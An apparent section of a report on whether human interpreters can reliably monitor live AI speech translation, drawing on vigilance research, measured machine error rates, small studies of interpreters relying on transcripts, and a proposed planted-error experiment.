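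Planting errors can change how people behave. Wolfe's results suggest that people find more when there is more to find, so a test with an error every minute would overstate how well a checker would do in a meeting with one error an hour. But at one error an hour, a two-hour session contains only two errors, so a realistic test needs many people or many sessions. Feedback can also affect the results. The performance of Mackworth's participants stopped declining when they were told after each signal whether they had caught it, so an experimenter who wants to measure the natural decline has to withhold the results until the end.

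## Interpreters checking machine output as it is spoken

Interpreters already follow one language while producing another for half an hour at a time, so they seem well suited to checking a machine that does the same. A monitor is a person who follows machine output live to catch errors. Some interpreting researchers expect monitoring to become a common job, while others doubt that anyone can do it well for long.

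### Who supports the idea and who objects

Fantinuoli (2025), in *Interpreting without intelligence*, suggests that interpreters may move from translating to supervising AI output and stepping in when communication breaks down. He points to aviation and medicine, where professionals remain central despite heavy automation. In a survey by Petrocheilou that Vlachopoulos describes, many of the 49 very experienced interpreters in Greece, Cyprus and Italy also thought they would become supervisors or quality controllers of machine output.

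In its *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting* (2024), the International Federation of Translators, which represents over 65,000 practitioners, opposes replacing interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised" machine interpreting. This wording leaves room for systems that a person supervises. In *The chain of responsibility*, Silvestri sees serious potential for harm when people need an interpreter to access other services and nobody is available to monitor the machine's output, correct it or step in.

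Companies already sell this kind of checking. Clevercast's *Enhanced live AI subtitles* offers one or two remote correctors for a live stream, depending on its length, and contrasts this with at least two local interpreters for each language.

One of the main objections Vlachopoulos collects is that monitors could become a "moral crumple zone", a term he takes from a 2026 law article by Htin. They would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An organiser could partly fix this by giving monitors the authority to stop the system and agreeing in advance who is responsible for its errors.

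His objection about attention is harder to settle by contract. He argues that if a system is usually right, the interpreter may have stopped paying close attention by the time it fails. He also argues that supervising requires specific training as well as skill in interpreting. He offers no measurements of how interpreters perform as monitors, so the warning rests on research in other fields.

Vlachopoulos's own examples also show why some monitoring is better than none. Platter and Eichmeyer-Hell documented unmonitored broadcasts in which AI captions included conversations from the wrong courts or covered only 16% of what people said. A monitor could notice these failures without unusual concentration, but a fluent sentence with one wrong number is much harder to spot.

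### Present arrangements

WHO wants staff who understand the languages to attend any internal meeting that uses AI interpreting, but does not say how they should intervene. These staff usually have to take part in the meeting too. WHO also recommends sending recordings to its interpretation team, which can find errors only after the meeting. Monitoring Wordly for long would have been difficult, because WHO's graders found its voice so monotonous that it was hard to follow for more than a few minutes.

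ITU plans to check quality live for 15 minutes of each test meeting. Its language staff and the department that organises the meeting will look for omissions, errors of meaning, and problems with terminology and style. They may also send participants a questionnaire. The checks help ITU compare suppliers. The tests are limited to events such as informal meetings and workshops.

A 15-minute check gives a rough idea of quality but is likely to miss rare, serious errors. If a system averages one critical error an hour, at random times, the chance that none falls within the 15 minutes is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. The check also doesn't protect listeners during the rest of the meeting.

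The person who enters the next speaker's language for ITU's systems has to listen throughout the meeting but acts only when the language changes. ITU says an advantage of AI is that it can work without the time limits of human interpreting, but those limits apply again if an organiser adds a human monitor.

### What a monitor has to do

A monitor has to understand the speaker about as well as an interpreter would. Listening only to the translation is easier but reveals only some errors. In a WHO test, graders who knew no Chinese judged whether the translation of one Chinese speech made sense. Such listeners can catch nonsense, but they have no reason to doubt "fell to about 70 per cent" when the speaker said "fell by about 70 per cent".

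The monitor then has to remember what the speaker said until the machine translates it. At 140 words a minute, a two-second delay means remembering about five words. The average delay that Xue and colleagues measured for one system translating into Japanese was 9.4 seconds, or about 22 words, and Wordly's longest delays come to about 75 words. Nobody can remember 75 words exactly while listening to the next 75. An interpreter who is falling behind can cut a phrase to catch up, but a monitor can't shorten the machine's delay.

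Comparing the two versions is also difficult because they overlap. When a sentence does not arrive, the monitor can't tell whether it is late or lost until the machine moves on to a later one. With captions, a monitor who reacts quickly may flag a wrong word that the software was about to overwrite.

Next, the monitor has to decide whether a difference matters. In the second part of the prepared speech, the best system that Ding tested made about two errors a minute, most of them minor. A monitor who corrected all of them would interrupt about twice a minute, but one who corrected only the serious errors would have to judge each error while the next sentence was arriving.

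Finally, the monitor has to act, and every way of doing so has a cost.

| Intervention | What the monitor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the text | Types the right wording into the caption or a chat box | Readers may already have moved on, or may miss the correction |
| Take over the voice | Mutes the machine and interprets | Has to start in the middle of the speech, often in the middle of a sentence |
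| Warn the room | Asks the chair to stop, and explains the error | Interrupts everyone, so it suits only serious errors |

Suppose the health official says that mortality "fell by" 70 per cent and the machine translates this as "fell to" four seconds later. A monitor who takes three seconds to be sure of the error and ten to type a correction finishes 17 seconds after the official spoke. At 140 words a minute, the official has said about 40 more words by then, and the monitor has probably not checked most of them.

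A monitor speaks only when stepping in, and so puts less effort into producing sentences than an interpreter does. But the monitor must follow the machine's output as well as the speaker, and remember details exactly enough to compare the two. The monitor also has to check whatever the machine produces, and can't condense a difficult passage as an interpreter can.

The task also differs from Mackworth's clock test, in which people knew exactly what a signal looked like and only had to press a key. A translation error can take almost any form, and the interpreter must correct it as well as notice it.

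### How many errors get through

Ding's results suggest how many errors a monitor would face with the systems of February 2026. The best system made five major errors in about seven and a half minutes of prepared speech, or 40 an hour. On one part of the interview, it made 11 in about seven minutes, or 94 an hour. The table shows how many errors a monitor would miss in an hour at illustrative hit rates, since nobody has measured real ones.

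| | Prepared speech | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 40 | 94 |
| Missed at a hit rate of 80% | 8 | 19 |
| Missed at a hit rate of 60% | 16 | 38 |
| Missed at 80%, if each correction takes 15 seconds | 12 | 37 |

The last row assumes that a monitor catches 80% of errors while listening but notices nothing while making a correction. The share caught is then

share caught = p ÷ (1 + p × r × t)

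where p is the hit rate while listening, r the number of errors an hour and t the length of a correction in hours. For the prepared speech, this gives 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8 × 40 ÷ 240), or about 71%. For the interview it gives 61%, because the monitor spends almost a quarter of the hour making corrections.

Even 80% may be optimistic. When Korybski and colleagues trained two evaluators, one found 90% of the errors the other had marked, but they worked from transcripts and didn't have to keep up with a speaker. Still, catching 28 of 40 major errors in an hour would help the audience a good deal, though whether the translation would then be good enough depends on what the other 12 were about.

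### Overload now, boredom later

Mackworth's participants had 24 signals an hour, not far below 40 major errors an hour, but the pointer jumped every second, so only one jump in 150 was a signal. If sentences average 20 words, a speaker at 140 words a minute produces 420 sentences an hour, and about one in ten would contain a major error. With errors this common, overload is probably a bigger problem than boredom, and interpreters' half-hour turns may be a better guide than Mackworth's clock-watching results.

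Better systems will change the balance between correct and mistaken objections. The next table assumes 420 sentences an hour, at most one major error per sentence, and a monitor who catches 80% of major errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct sentences.

| Major errors an hour | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 19 | 63% |
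| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 21 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 21 | 4% |

At one error an hour, the monitor would raise about 21 false alarms and catch less than one real error on average. A sensible monitor would soon object only when certain, which would reduce the false alarms but also miss more real errors. People watching for rare signals in laboratory studies tend to adopt the same stricter criterion.

Listening is just as hard with a better machine, since the speaker still talks at 140 words a minute and the monitor still has to remember every sentence until the translation arrives. The monitor would have much of an interpreter's workload but almost nothing to correct, and could become tired and complacent. The remaining errors may also be harder to hear. Ding suggests that the risk of wrong information may be greatest where machines do best, because the stronger systems sometimes produced concise,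 idiomatic Chinese when translating the prepared speech.

A monitor who prevents 32 major errors an hour is easy to justify, but one who prevents 0.8 is worth having only if a single error could do serious damage, as in a briefing on drug doses.

### Interpreters who trust the screen

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how many errors interpreters catch when they monitor a machine, or whether that number falls over time. The closest evidence comes from interpreters who use live captions or other prompts while translating. They do part of the same task, because they have to notice when the text on screen doesn't match what the speaker said.

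Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025), in *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, tested four recent interpreting graduates in August 2024. Each interpreted scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient without help, with recognised terms and numbers on screen, with a full automatic transcript, and with a ChatGPT summary of the transcript. The video paused after each utterance, so the interpreters did not have to listen and speak at once. About 15% to 20% of the English words in the transcripts were wrong.

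The full transcript improved the average NTR score from 96.6% to 98.8% and cut omissions from 101 to 26, but substitutions fell only from 60 to 50. This suggests that a screen helps people remember what a speaker said but is much less effective at stopping them from saying something wrong. Machines' errors are mostly distortions, so the smaller improvement in substitutions is more relevant to monitoring.

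Some substitutions came from errors in the on-screen transcript. The doctor prescribed 60 mg of the steroid prednisone a day, the transcript showed "60 minutes", and one interpreter told the patient to take it for about 60 minutes a day. In another case, the transcript omitted "oedema" from a list of things the patient did not have, and the interpreter said "allergies" instead. Three of the four interpreters said they relied mainly on their own listening, but the copied errors and preliminary eye-tracking data suggest that they looked at the screen often.

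Number prompts can mislead even when they are correct, because interpreters still have to understand the sentence around the number. In one example, a doctor said that the patient's creatinine had fallen to 1.6 and that urea had improved to 50, down from 70. The screen listed the two terms and the three figures. The interpreter told the patient that the levels "are 1.6, 50 and 70", which leaves out the improvement and gives three results for two tests. Tan and colleagues also review studies in which prompts helped. In a 2018 experiment by Desmet and colleagues, accuracy on numbers rose from 56.5% to 86.5% when slides displayed them.

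These results come from four trainees, so they cannot show how often interpreters copy errors. Prandi (2023) points out in *Computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting* that many findings on interpreters' digital tools come from small experiments with students. The trainees were also interpreting at the time, and someone who was only monitoring might have noticed "60 minutes". But the trainees had heard the doctor say "mg" seconds earlier, and the task paused for them, so someone monitoring continuous speech could easily make the same mistake.

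A transcript can still be valuable. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), an interpreter who built his own captioning tool describes being unable to tell by ear whether a speaker had said "proton" or "photon", then settling it with a glance at the screen. He considers this the tool's most useful feature, though this is his impression and not a measured effect. The glance helps only if the software recognized the word correctly. If it shows the wrong one, the interpreter may say it with more confidence than a guess deserves.

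This matters for monitors because a cascade system translates its own transcript. In one of Ding's recordings, Amodei mentioned "engineering leads" at his company. One system transcribed this as "engineering leaks" and produced Chinese about a leak of engineering information, followed by a question about who did it. A monitor who compared the Chinese with the transcript would have found that they matched. Most of the best system's major errors in the second part of the prepared speech also began in its transcript, so a monitor who relied on reading the transcript could have missed them.

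The transcript can also be wrong when the translation is right. In an example from the interpreter who built his own tool, the transcript called Egypt "the biggest F recipient", but the Chinese translation correctly referred to "foreign investment". A monitor who trusted the transcript would have objected to a correct phrase. Monitors therefore need to listen to the speaker and treat the transcript as a memory aid.

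Interpreters may also look more at the translation than at the transcript. *Visual Processing during Computer-Assisted...*, from the eye-tracking equipment maker SR Research, summarises an experiment in which interpreters first repeated a speech into recognition software. They spent less than 4% of their viewing time on the live transcript, which would leave little opportunity to catch its mistakes. When they later produced the translated speech, they spent 48–63% of their time looking at the machine translation and 17–29% looking at the transcript. It is natural to read the translation when delivering it, but someone monitoring the output who did the same would have less to check it against.

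### Correcting live translation in a chat box

Liang and Lu came closest to testing a monitor's work. Their students corrected machine-translated subtitles during a chat show, sports news and an academic talk by typing in the chat box of a video meeting, so viewers had to look back and forth between the subtitles and the corrections.

Forty-four students preferred the subtitles corrected by a person, 34 preferred software-assisted interpreting, and only two chose uncorrected machine translation. Viewers evidently valued the human correction, even in a clumsy format.

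This does not show how well the correctors worked, because Liang and Lu did not report what share of errors the students caught or how late the corrections appeared. Each session lasted only five minutes, too short to show fatigue, and Liang and Lu set the speaking rate for the interpreters at 80 to 100 words a minute, well below Sunak's 140. In an interview afterwards, one student said the hardest part was reading the transcript, listening to the speaker and judging the context, all under time pressure. If this is difficult for five minutes, overload is a serious concern for longer sessions.

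### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test monitoring directly by planting errors in real machine output. They would record several speeches, correct every error in the machine translations, then insert known errors and have the system's own synthetic voice read the result. The planted errors should resemble those that machines make, such as wrong numbers, lost negatives, plausible misreadings and missing sentences. Professional interpreters would hear both the speaker and the translation, press a key at each error and briefly say what was wrong.

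Some interpreters would work for 20 minutes, some for 40 and some for 90. They should all hear the same passages, in different orders, and get no feedback until the end. The main result would be the hit rate, or share of errors caught, in each ten-minute period. Researchers should also record false alarms and response times.

A realistic error rate determines how many people the experiment needs. At 40 errors an hour, one person hears six or seven in ten minutes, and 30 people hear about 200. That is enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, though not by a wide margin. At four errors an hour, the same 30 people hear 20 errors, so researchers would need about ten times as many people or sessions. They should test both rates, since systems are moving from the higher to the lower.

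A hit rate that is low from the first ten minutes and stays level would suggest that monitors are overloaded, and shorter shifts would not help much. If the hit rate starts high and falls, the false alarms would show whether monitors need rest or have only become more reluctant to object. A second version in which monitors also type corrections would show how much they miss while typing.

In *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Su and Li (2025) studied where professionals look when they interpret with technological assistance. The same method could show whether interpreters checking machine output were looking at the transcript, the translation or neither when they missed an error.

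### Rotation, planted errors and automatic flags

Rotating monitors has the best support, from interpreters' half-hour turns and from Mackworth's experiments, though monitors may need shorter turns than interpreters do. ITU reported paying suppliers roughly $150 to $300 an hour for all its languages, but if each of its six languages needed two monitors taking turns, a meeting would need 12 people, about as many as it takes to staff the interpreting booths. Organisers who want to save money are unlikely to accept that cost, so monitoring is more realistic for a meeting in two languages.

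Planted errors would show organisers how well a monitor performs and would keep errors frequent enough to hold the monitor's attention. They are easiest to use with captions, where the software can show a false word only on the monitor's screen and reveal that it was planted after the monitor responds. With a synthetic voice, the monitor would need a separate audio feed. Either way, the software must keep corrections of planted errors from reaching the audience. Planted errors also take the monitor's time away from real ones, so they make little sense for a system that already makes 40 major errors an hour. They would be more useful if real errors fell to one or two an hour.

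Automatic flags point the monitor to passages that are probably wrong. In Slator's *How AI is Standardizing Interpreting Quality*, the interpreting company Boostlingo shows a tool that uses three AI "judges" to score an interpreted call and bookmark transcript passages for human evaluators. A live version would have to be much faster. Tan and colleagues cite research in which students kept their accuracy and fluency when number prompts arrived three seconds late, so a similar delay might be acceptable for flags.

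The most promising flag would compare two speech recognisers from different developers and mark any name or number on which they disagreed. This could catch errors such as "60 minutes" for "60 mg", if the second recogniser transcribed "mg". It would not catch the translation of the "march" of progress as the month, because the word was transcribed correctly. Monitors might also learn to check only the flagged passages, as people in the flight simulator neglected gauges that a program was monitoring. A fair test should therefore compare how often monitors with and without flags miss the errors that the flags don't mark.

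The person can also work on the input rather than the output, as in the respeaking method that Korybski and colleagues tested in 2022. This keeps the person busy the whole time, and one respeaker can serve every target language. Respeaking would suit prepared speeches best, because most of the best system's major errors on Ding's interview did not come from recognition. Those errors would still have reached listeners unless someone who knew both languages also checked the translation.
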